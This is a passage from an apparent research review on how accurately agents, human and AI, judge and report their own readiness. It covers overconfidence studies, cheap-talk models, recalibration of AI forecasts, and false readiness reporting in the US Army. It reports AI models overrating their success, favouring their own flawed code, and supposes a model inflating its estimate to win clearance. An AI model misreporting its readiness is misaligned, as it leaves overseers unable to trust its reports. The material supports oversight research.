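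Medical licensing systems often rely on doctors to identify what they need to learn. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies that compared self-ratings with an outside measure. Of the 20 comparisons in those studies, seven showed a positive relation and 13 showed little or no relation, or an inverse one. In one study, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in injecting a knee joint and then injected a simulated knee. The more confident ones tended to do worse (correlation −0.25). In another study, of 178 physicians, those who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox did better on test cases.

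Many of the studies were small, and their methods differed too much for Davis and colleagues to pool the results. Still, several found that the least skilled or the most confident people judged themselves least accurately. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware*, argue that poor performers lack the skills they would need to notice their mistakes. Weighing impressions against expectations would also produce some of this pattern, because anyone who does much worse than expected will tend to overestimate their result. On either explanation, the agents that the principal most needs to hold back give the least reliable reports of their own readiness.

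### Predicted and actual completion times

People can be much better at telling cases apart when they forecast a particular piece of work, and still be far too optimistic. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo when they would submit their honours theses, which were nearly finished. The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late.

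The 33 students who submitted before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the whole group met their own best estimate. The researchers also asked students when they would submit if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half the students met theirs. Yet the correlation between best estimates and actual times was 0.77. A supervisor could have used the best estimates to rank students by how long they would take, and adding three weeks to each estimate would have made the dates about right on average.

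In a second study, 104 students chose tasks they intended to finish within a week. They were 74% sure, on average, of finishing their academic task by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. Boasting doesn't seem to be the cause, because students were just as optimistic when they knew the researchers would check their accuracy. Some people do exaggerate their confidence deliberately, such as the advisers in Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (2021), who expressed more confidence than they privately felt.

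Buehler and colleagues then had 78 students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. Of the thoughts the researchers could make out on the tapes, 71% were about plans for the task, 3% about problems that might arise and 1% about past problems. The students could remember earlier delays when asked, but they blamed one-off causes more for their own lateness than for a friend's. This made their past delays seem to have little bearing on the next task.

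### Are these errors irrational?

Some well-known evidence of overconfidence is weaker than it looks. In *Overconfident about overconfidence*, Collins cites a finding that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. The economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra argued in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011) that a result like this doesn't prove anyone overconfident, because most members of a group can have good reason to think they are probably in the top half.

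Suppose that 50 of 100 trainees are strong and pass a trial exercise 90% of the time, while the other 50 are weak and pass it half the time. Nobody knows at first which kind they are. After one trial, 45 strong and 25 weak trainees have passed. Each of these 70 can calculate a 45/70, or 0.64, chance of being strong. So 70 trainees will say they are probably in the better half, and 25 of them will be wrong, although all have reasoned correctly. The 30 who failed put their chance at 5/30, or 0.17. Across all 100 trainees, these estimates average exactly 0.5, the true share of strong trainees.

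We can use that average to test how much this argument can justify. If 93% of drivers each think it slightly more likely than not that they are in the better half, their probabilities add up to a little under 47 per 100 drivers. The better half has 50 places, so the beliefs could all be reasonable. Collins also mentions that 25% of American high school seniors believe they are in the top 1% at getting along with others. If each thinks this more likely than not, their probabilities add up to at least 12.5 per 100 students, but the top 1% has only one place. Students reasoning correctly from a shared and accurate starting point couldn't arrive at these beliefs, though they may have had different ideas of what getting along means.

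The objection does not account for overprecision either. If people start from accurate beliefs and update them correctly, the ranges they are 90% sure of will contain the truth about 90% of the time. Before a quiz, Moore and Healy's participants expected to score 5.36 on average, close to the overall average of about 5.2, but their ranges were still too narrow. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory does little to explain why.

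The planning studies also give good evidence of optimism. Students who were 74% sure of meeting a date met it 37% of the time. A skewed distribution can't explain that gap, though it could explain why the average thesis was late, since a few very long delays raise the average. An unlucky week is also an unlikely explanation, because the optimism recurred across groups with different tasks. Long practice doesn't always remove such errors. According to Collins, professional golfers typically believe they sink about 75% of six-foot putts, when the average is closer to 55%.

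The overestimates on hard quizzes are different, because sensible updating can explain them. These errors would largely cancel out over a fair mix of easy and hard tasks, but not if the principal asks mainly about hard ones. An agent that overestimates itself through sensible updating will also fail just as often as one that does so from vanity, so the principal should correct the forecast in either case.

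### What overconfidence does to a report

An overconfident agent may also choose its words differently. *Confidence and Competence in Communication* (Kawamura, 2013) studies this by extending Crawford and Sobel's model of graded reports. The agent now has only an impression of the right level of authority, from 0 to 1, and the impression is either exactly right or pure noise. The principal thinks the impression is right with probability p, and the agent thinks it is right with probability c. Each knows what the other thinks. The agent is overconfident if c is greater than p, which is a form of overprecision.

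Let p be 0.6 and c be 0.9, and suppose both sides want the level to be right. With no information, the best guess is 0.5. If the agent truthfully reports an impression of 0.9, the principal grants 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The agent thinks the right level is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so it would rather have reported a higher number. If its impression is 0.1, the principal grants 0.26 and the agent wants 0.14, so it would rather have reported a lower one.

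Because the principal expects the agent to exaggerate, extreme reports become vague. If the agent uses three grades, the middle one covers impressions from 0.4 to 0.6, while the top and bottom grades each cover a range twice as wide. The principal loses information even though both want the same thing. A report with two grades, divided at 0.5, works no matter how overconfident the agent is, because it leaves no room to exaggerate.

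Admati and Pfleiderer (2004) had already found, in *Broadcasting Opinions with an Overconfident Sender*, that an overconfident sender's extreme ratings are less precise. They also found that overconfidence can improve communication by ruling out less informative equilibria. As Kawamura describes their model, the sender chooses from a fixed list of messages and has no bias apart from overconfidence. Kawamura lets the number of messages vary and adds a sender who wants a higher level than the receiver does.

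When an agent wants more authority than it should have, some overconfidence in its own impression can make its report more informative. Suppose it wants 0.1 too much authority. If the agent and the principal both believe its impression is 60% reliable, the report can have at most two grades, and the boundary between them is at 0.17, so the agent gives itself the top grade most of the time. If the agent alone believes its impression is 90% reliable, the boundary in a two-grade report rises to 0.33, closer to 0.5, where the report would be most informative. When the agent's impression is low, overconfidence tempts it to understate, which partly offsets its bias toward overstating. The largest bias at which any informative report is possible also rises, from 0.15 to 0.30.

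This benefit arises only if the principal knows how reliable the agent is and discounts its reports accordingly. It also comes only from overprecision, which pushes reports towards both extremes. An agent that overestimates its readiness always wants more authority than it should have, so its error adds to the bias.

Underconfident agents tend to choose the middle grade instead. In one of Kawamura's examples, the principal believes the agent's impression is always right, but the agent gives it only a 55% chance of being right. With three grades to choose from, the agent picks the middle one, in effect "I'm not sure", five times out of six. By the principal's estimate, the average squared error is then 0.048, compared with 0.021 if the agent has to answer yes or no. A principal who trusts an agent's judgement more than the agent does may therefore learn more by removing the middle option.

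### What improves self-assessment

In two studies, feedback did little to improve how accurately people judged their own performance. Moore and Healy's participants saw the correct answers and their own score after every quiz, but their estimates did not steadily improve over the 18 rounds. People can't tell from earlier scores how well they have answered new questions. In the knee-injection study, training and feedback only marginally improved the match between confidence and skill, and overconfidence persisted.

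Trying a task first can help people judge more realistically how certain to be about their performance. In the quiz experiment, 55% of scores fell within the ranges people gave before a quiz, and 86% fell within the ranges they gave after it. But trying the task may do little to make self-ratings better at distinguishing stronger performers from weaker ones. In the four meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings had a correlation with performance of 0.27 when made before a test and 0.29 when made after it.

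People rate themselves somewhat more accurately on a particular skill than on their overall ability. Self-ratings of specific skills had an average correlation of 0.28 with performance, which is still low, against 0.18 for global ratings. Krizan (Iowa State University, 2014) explains that specific criteria leave people less freedom in how they interpret an ability. "Can you inject this joint?" is therefore a better question than "Are you a competent doctor?" However, Davis and colleagues reviewed a study that found the opposite pattern. Its 12 trainee doctors agreed with observers on six of seven broad ratings of how they had assessed a patient for dementia, but on none of 17 specific items.

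Forecasters can use comparable past cases to remove bias from a forecast, but only if they connect those cases to the task at hand. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. A control group predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled when they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out the finish date their usual habits implied and described how they might come to finish then.

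| | Control | Recall only | Recall linked to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average error in either direction (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling the past did not significantly change the predictions on its own. When people linked the past to the task, their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average, but individual predictions were no more accurate, because more of them were now too late. The correction would help a principal who clears many similar tasks, but it wouldn't help much in deciding which of them to clear.

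The principal can also make the comparison without the agent. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes reference class forecasting, in which a planner collects similar past projects, finds how their outcomes were distributed, and compares the new project with them. A principal that needs to be 90% sure of a delivery date can start with the time it took for 90% of comparable projects to finish, and adjust that estimate only for good reasons.

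Another option is to ask someone who knows the agent. *Flawed Self-Assessment*, a review of research on health, education and work, reports that other people's predictions are sometimes more accurate than a person's own. But outsiders also make errors. In Buehler and colleagues' final study, observers relied more on the students' past experiences than the students did, and overestimated how long the students would take.

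## How well AI systems predict their own success

AI systems make some of the same errors as people when judging their own readiness. Researchers can measure these errors closely by asking a model for a forecast, having it attempt the task many times and using automatic tests to check whether it succeeded. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended this research to agents, which must get a series of file edits, commands and test runs right.

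### Forecasts before the work

In the first of three experiments, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks in one attempt. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the tasks in separate runs. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before giving its forecast.

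Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate. Most still did better than chance at giving higher forecasts to the tasks they could do. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. A principal therefore can't assume that a more capable model will predict its own success more accurately.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, a much larger model and one of the strongest with openly available weights. The tasks required typing commands into a computer terminal, for instance to configure a system or repair a code repository. Each model estimated its probability of success from the task description alone. The study then measured each model's actual success rate over up to 32 attempts per task.

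| Model | Success rate, easier tasks | Overconfidence, easier tasks | Success rate, harder tasks | Overconfidence, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (small) | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |
| Tmax-9B (small) | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| GLM-5.2 (large) | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |

On the easier tasks, all three models predicted success rates of about 77% to 86%, but their actual success rates varied much more. The large model was less overconfident mainly because it succeeded more often. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

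All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. This resembles the hard-easy effect in people, though the increase in overconfidence was only two or three points.

### Deciding which tasks to accept

Barkan and colleagues' second experiment used the one-dollar coding contracts on which Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be more selective. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row. For each one, it stated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. If it accepted, it did the work and learned the result before seeing the next contract. The researchers ran 512 such sequences, mixing tasks that every model had solved with tasks that every model had failed.

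The models' choices were roughly rational given their own forecasts. For each model, a minimum predicted chance of success, adjusted for its earnings so far, reproduced nearly all its decisions to accept or decline. These minimums were somewhat cautious, at better than even odds. The models accepted too many contracts because they overestimated their chances of success, not because they ignored the cost of failure.

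These results suggest that when an agent takes bad risks, the principal should correct the agent's estimates of its chances of success before telling it to be more careful.

### Forecasts during and after the work

People gave more realistic ranges for their quiz scores after taking the quiz than before. AI agents don't reliably improve this way. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software bugs to fix, with up to 70 tool calls for each bug. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

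The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after the first step. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first made their forecasts more informative. Their confidence then rose gradually on the other tasks too, and the advantage disappeared. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

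Kaddour and colleagues had one instance of a model attempt a repair and a separate instance of the same model estimate whether the attempt would succeed. The second instance could read files but could not change them or run tests. Using separate instances let the researchers vary what the second one saw without changing the model. It also meant that the second instance had no memory of doing the work, unlike an agent reporting on its own attempt.

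The judges estimated the chance of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across about four files. They made estimates before the work, partway through it and after it. Some judges of finished work were told to look for bugs before estimating.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
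| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models told successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information beforehand. The differences weren't statistically significant, as the sample contained only 22 to 35 successes per model. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. In this study, having the finished code didn't clearly improve the forecasts.

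One possible reason is that plausible code raises the judge's estimate. In a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the judge first gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. The judge raised its estimate to 82% after reading the finished code, which looked sensible, but the change failed.

Judges who watched the work in progress became less confident between its first and third quarters. Their average estimated chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the drop was similar on successful and unsuccessful attempts, so a principal who stopped every run in which confidence was falling would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

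Barkan and colleagues found that confidence tended to rise during the work, while Kaddour and colleagues found that it fell. The two studies used different models and tasks. Barkan's team had the agent judge its own progress, whereas Kaddour's had a separate instance judge it from the log. Neither study shows which of these differences explains the opposite results.

### Results from newer models

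More recent models have also overestimated their work. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs without seeing the original source code, then scored their results from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves 20 points too high on average, and their scores had little relation to how well they had done. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that earned less than 50.

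Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. This may reflect the tasks more than the model's judgement, because its work scored 96.8% on average, compared with 82.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which left it little room to guess too high. When both models did badly at rebuilding the PHP programming language, each gave itself about 70%, but their true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

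The same study shows that a model can look well calibrated by luck. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not tell long tasks from short ones, and both tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the task. Claude Opus 4.8's runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its forecasts were only slightly too long on average. GPT-5.5 usually finished in under 20 minutes, and its forecasts were off by a factor of four.

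Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested how well ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reviewed finished code. They chose requests that a model had got wrong on one attempt and right on another, and gave reviewers each version separately. Reviewers could write and run their own tests, and didn't know who had written the code. They correctly judged whether the code was right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

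Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten models, accepted 77% of the wrong versions and rejected only 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it still accepted 40% of the wrong versions and rejected 58% of the correct ones.

A principal learns little from such a review. By Bayes' rule, if a piece of code has a 50% chance of being right before review, approval from Claude Opus 5.5 raises that chance to about 54%, and rejection lowers it to about 25%. Approval from GPT-6 Astra changes it by less than one percentage point.

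Several models were also more likely to accept their own code. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own wrong versions, compared with 75% of other models'. The three GPT models accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong versions, compared with 37% to 52% of others'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct versions, so they weren't better judges of their own work. The models didn't know who had written the code they were reviewing, so they may have been repeating the assumptions that had produced the mistake.

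This test was deliberately hard. Both versions answered the same request, so knowing which requests were harder did not help a reviewer. The author had also submitted each wrong version as finished, so the only mistakes left were ones it had not already fixed.

Reviewers did better in Suvarna and colleagues' test, where they read logs of commands and results from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and tried to pick the best one. On the easier tasks, GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 42% for random choices and 85% for perfect ones. A small model's failures are probably easier to spot, especially when the log shows error messages.

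### Whether the forecasts are sincere

None of these studies gave a model a reason to lie. In the contract experiment, the model itself decided whether to accept the work, so it had no one to persuade. It could have avoided losses by declining contracts when it thought its chances were poor. Instead, it kept accepting contracts it then failed, which suggests that its high forecasts were sincere. In the other studies, the models gained nothing by giving a high estimate or approving a piece of code.

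The results are evidence about overconfidence but provide little evidence about misreporting. A model might give a researcher an honest estimate of 70%, then report 95% when it needs a higher figure to get clearance. It could thus exaggerate an estimate that was already too high. The findings also come mostly from programming and other computer tasks with automatic grading, where "success" is more clearly defined than in most work.

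### Recalibrating on past outcomes

A principal who has records of an agent's past forecasts can replace each new forecast with the agent's actual success rate on past tasks where it made the same forecast.

| Agent's forecast | Tasks | Successes | Recalibrated forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 60% | 40 | 8 | 20% |

The agent's forecasts average 78%, but it succeeds only 32% of the time. If the principal gains 2 from each success and loses 1 from each failure, clearing a task is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above one third. A principal who believed the original forecasts would clear all 100 tasks, gain 64 and lose 68, for a net loss of 4. With the recalibrated forecasts, the principal would clear only the first 60, gain 48 and lose 36, for a net gain of 12.

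Agents usually give more than two different figures, so the principal needs a formula that covers the values in between. Platt scaling is a common one. It converts a forecast p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then multiplies by one number and adds another, both chosen to fit past outcomes. In this example the formula is

new log-odds = 0.55 × old log-odds − 1.61.

It turns 90% into 40% and 60% into 20%, as in the table, and would turn a forecast of 75% into about 27%.

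Recalibration keeps the tasks in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.61. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 1, the threshold is 0.5, and a principal using the recalibrated estimates clears no tasks. This avoids the net loss of 36 from clearing every task, but it gives up the 32 tasks that the agent would have completed. The principal needs new information to find them.

Tests on real models show the same limit. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models' forecasts about scientific evidence. For the four models without special training, calibration error fell by a factor of 5 to 11, but their ability to rank outcomes barely changed. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), one model answered 89.2% of a set of questions correctly, but its confidence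 separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.509).

Forecasts that rank tasks only weakly can still be useful if the principal corrects for overconfidence. In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post to their contract study, Barkan and colleagues calculated what GPT-4.1 would earn on one-dollar contracts that it could fulfil half the time. Its forecasts were so high that it would accept every contract and earn nothing on average. If it accepted only contracts with forecasts above a cut-off based on its actual results, it would earn about 10 cents per contract, compared with 50 cents for a perfect forecaster. The benefit largely disappeared when the model could do nearly all of the tasks or hardly any of them.

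The record must be large enough to trust. In the example, 24 successes out of 60 could easily come from a true success rate between about 28% and 52%. The record should also come from the same model. For the three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested, subtracting the overconfidence measured on the easier tasks would have made the average forecast on the harder ones accurate to within about 3 points. But subtracting 20 points from Claude Opus 5's self-scores because Claude Opus 4.8's had been 20 points too high would have made them less accurate, since Claude Opus 5's were usually too low already.

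### Showing a model its failures

The principal can also show the agent how its earlier attempts turned out, rather than correcting the forecasts itself. Barkan and colleagues did this in the contract experiment, where the prompt also told models to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned considerably more by the ninth contract, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still earned almost nothing.

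All the models remained overconfident. By the ninth contract, they still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%, although they could do only half of the tasks. Most became only slightly better at ranking tasks, and several smaller models got worse. Including failures in the prompt therefore helped mainly by making some models decline more work.

### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

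Asking a judge to look for bugs can lower its forecast, either by making it more pessimistic about everything or by leading it to a real fault. To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell on successful and failed repairs.

| Model | Fall on successful repairs | Fall on failed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
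| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The bug-finding prompt only made GPT-5.2-Codex more pessimistic. Applying Platt scaling to its ordinary estimates worked better, reducing the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. To calculate this error, researchers group similar forecasts, find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps. A forecaster that gave every repair a 35% chance would have zero error here, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone choose among the repairs.

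For Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the estimates fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones, so the prompt seems to have added information. The evidence is weak, because neither model's difference was statistically significant. In one failed repair, the agent had added a missing identifier to the list of data that a library website fetched. An ordinary reviewer gave the repair an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later step would leave the identifier out of the result.

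Information of this kind could let the principal clear some of the tasks that recalibration ruled out in the earlier example. Suppose a search for bugs divides the 60 tasks with a 90% forecast into two groups of 30. It finds no serious fault in the first group, where 18 succeed, but finds problems in the second, where 6 succeed. With a threshold of 0.5, the principal can clear the first group for a net gain of 6. Lowering all 60 forecasts by the same amount would not have shown which 30 to clear.

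In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, the search raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. If a principal finds that the estimates fall equally for good and bad work, recalibrating them is cheaper.

### Training on real outcomes

Training can also improve an agent's ability to rank its chances of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state its confidence at each step of a task, rewarding it more the closer its confidence was to the eventual outcome. On recorded attempts at a simulated shopping task, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.85.

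Part of that ranking ability came from two easy clues, the step number and the length of the model's output. A simple predictor that used only these clues reached an AUROC of 0.80. After Hathidara removed their influence, the trained model's confidence still had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.51 before training.

The improvement in ranking was smaller when the agent learned from its own live attempts at a different set of tasks. The AUROC in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a model that had learned only to state its confidence in the right format. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

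The trained agent mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could help a principal decide which tasks to assign it, but would help less in deciding whether to accept a particular piece of finished work.

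## How people and organisations misreport readiness

An agent that judges its own readiness accurately can still misreport it, and game theory predicts that it will whenever it benefits from doing so. In experiments, people misreport less than the theory predicts, so even a self-interested agent's report can carry some information. But armies and companies often make it harder to report honestly than falsely, and their readiness reports can then carry very little information.

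### Senders who tell more truth than they need to

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's prediction that less information passes from sender to receiver as their interests diverge. In each round, a computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it only to the sender. The sender then sent the receiver a true or false message about the number, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9.

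If the number was s and the action was a, the receiver earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 10|s + d − a|^1.4. The receiver therefore wanted the action to match the number, while the sender wanted it to be higher by d. Both players knew d. Most players were UCLA undergraduates, and no two played together more than once, so nobody could earn a particular partner's trust.

| Gap d | Most that the sender can convey in theory | Number and message: predicted correlation | Number and message: actual | Message and action: predicted correlation | Message and action: actual |
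|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | Whether it is below 5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the gap grew. But at the three larger gaps, senders revealed more than the theory allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than it predicts. At the largest gap, senders sent "9" in 332 of 580 rounds. The true number averaged about 6 when they sent "9" and under 3 when they sent "1".

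Individuals varied widely around the average. In one session, 32 people played 31 rounds at the largest gap. As senders, two mostly told the truth, eight mostly exaggerated by about the size of the gap, and ten mostly sent "9" whatever the number was. Four mostly followed the strategy that earned the most against these receivers, and the other eight had no clear pattern. The group showed no sign of becoming less truthful with practice, but Cai and Wang mention an earlier 60-round experiment in which senders did. Players in that experiment learned how other pairs had fared.

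Given how the receivers behaved, a sender who always told the truth would have earned about 23 points a round, compared with 50 for the best strategy.

The senders' extra honesty helped only a receiver who discounted their messages by about the right amount, and a principal should likewise discount such messages. A receiver who believed every message would have earned 58 points a round on average. One who ignored the messages and always chose 5 would have earned 72, and one who made the best use of them, for instance by choosing 6 after hearing "9", would have earned 77. The actual receivers averaged 66, so they would have done better to ignore the messages.

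People also tend to keep promises that nobody can enforce. Douthit, Kearney and Stevens (2012), in *Can Agent Cheap Talk Mitigate Agency Problems*, had principals hire agents whose effort they couldn't see and could barely infer from output. When agents could first promise a level of effort, they earned higher pay and worked harder, and the principals' expected profit rose. But a false report that a unit's vehicles run differs from a promise of effort, because the unit can't make it true by trying harder on the day.

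### What a lie costs the person telling it

A sender's message depends partly on guesses about the receiver, which makes it hard to tell how much the sender cares about honesty. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, studied a simpler situation, in which a person rolls a die in private, or makes some other random draw, and earns more money for reporting a higher result. Nobody can prove that any one person lied, but researchers can compare a group's reports with what chance would produce.

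Abeler and colleagues combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They scored the reports on a scale where 0 means a group earned what honest reporting would bring, and 1 means everyone claimed the highest payment. The average was 0.23, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Stakes ranged from a few cents to $50, and raising them barely changed the result.

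Many of the people who lied exaggerated less than they could have. In studies with six possible outcomes, people reported the second-highest one more often than would be expected by chance, although reporting the highest would have earned them more.

Abeler and colleagues ran experiments to test why people hold back from lying. Participants drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope and reported its value. When 10% of the chips were worth £10, 45% of participants claimed to have drawn one, and this rose to 87% when 60% of the chips were worth £10. If nobody understated their draw, about 39% of those who drew a £4 chip lied in the first case and 67% in the second. One explanation is that a claim looks less suspicious when more people can truthfully make it. If so, an unready unit will find it easier to report "ready" when most other units are ready.

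In another experiment, participants overstated their draws less when the experimenters could see the true draw, even though the experimenters couldn't link it to a name. Of the explanations Abeler and colleagues considered, only two fitted all the results. In both, people care about being honest and about looking honest.

To show how the two motives might combine, they fitted a simple model to the die-roll data. Each extra point on the die adds 1 to a person's utility. Lying subtracts a fixed 3, plus a reputation penalty. The penalty is the share of liars among people who report the same number, multiplied by a weight that varies from 0 to 12 across people. In equilibrium, about 37% of those who report a six and 15% of those who report a five are lying.

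In the model, people who roll a three or higher tell the truth because they could gain at most 3 by lying, which doesn't exceed the fixed cost. Among people who roll a one, about 38% claim a six, 18% claim a five and 44% tell the truth. The same person may therefore lie only when there is enough to gain.

This kind of aversion to lying makes a readiness report more informative, but perhaps not informative enough. Suppose an agent gains 1 if the principal clears it and it succeeds, and loses nothing if it fails. If its readiness is below the principal's threshold of 0.9, saying "ready" is a lie, and the agent loses C by telling it. It will still lie whenever its readiness is above C, so C acts as the agent's own threshold. If all levels of readiness are equally likely, as in the earlier example, C must be at least 0.8 for the principal to be right to act on "ready", which means lying must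 feel nearly as bad as success feels good.

A person who rolls a two and reports a six knows they are lying, but a person who says "90% of our vehicles are ready" may not feel that they are, because that statement leaves more room for interpretation.

### Requirements that nobody can meet

Wong and Gerras studied the US Army's mandatory training and found that commanders were required to do more of it than they could. A 2002 Army War College study had counted 297 days of required training for company commanders, who had 256 days to do it in. In 2012, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where companies were preparing for deployment and found that the companies could not complete all their mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of them.

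Commanders still had to certify that they had met the requirements. They could rarely report that they hadn't, because the Army had little tolerance for shortfalls and other commanders were reporting full compliance. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85% compliance would look like the only one in the Army who had failed.

When every company reports 100%, headquarters learns nothing from the figure. A company that did 86% of the training can't show that it did more than one that did half. This is the babbling outcome from game theory, but here the requirement causes it, and even a commander who cares about honesty has no acceptable way to tell the truth.

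Wong and Gerras talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, and with some civilians. Officers usually began by denying ever making a false report, but examples started to emerge after about 20 minutes. One captain described nine-man squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready. He believed they would all break down if he were ordered to move them the next day, but thought the figure didn't matter because it only filled a box on a slide.

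These discussions can't show how often officers make false reports, because Wong and Gerras didn't draw a random sample or compare reports with records, and they chose which remarks to quote. Their claim that officers routinely lie rests on similar accounts from people of different ranks at several posts. They also cite a 1970 Army War College study, which found that inaccurate reporting was "rampant" and that officers of every grade it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, perceived it.

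The officers did not think of themselves as dishonest. In a survey of more than 20,000 members of the Army, 93% said that its values, which include honour and integrity, matched their own. Wong and Gerras explain the contradiction with a psychological idea called ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. Officers described false reporting as "checking the box" or "giving them what they want", and some called it prioritising or accepting risk. They had to certify so many things that their signatures came to mean little to them. Most would have been very uncomfortable lying to a superior face to face about training they hadn't done, but ticking a box on a form was easier.

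Ethical fading may explain why people who give up most of what they could gain by lying about a die roll will sign a false training record. If they don't see the record as a lie, they don't feel the discomfort of lying. If so, a principal may get a more honest answer by asking a specific question in person, such as "Could these vehicles drive 100 kilometres tomorrow?"

The officers took more care with some reports than with others. They said they reported enemy contact and requests to evacuate casualties promptly and accurately, because they knew what the information was for. One said he would be accurate if a commander needed the figure, but less careful if it was going to a staff office and wouldn't affect an important decision.

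Wong and Gerras argue against the defence that officers lie only about trivial matters to save time for important ones. They point out that officers disagree about what is trivial. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had fired a weapon by accident, while others considered this a serious breach of discipline. A report's reader also can't tell whether its author thought it mattered. The vehicle figure seemed unimportant for months but would have mattered a great deal on the day the unit had to move.

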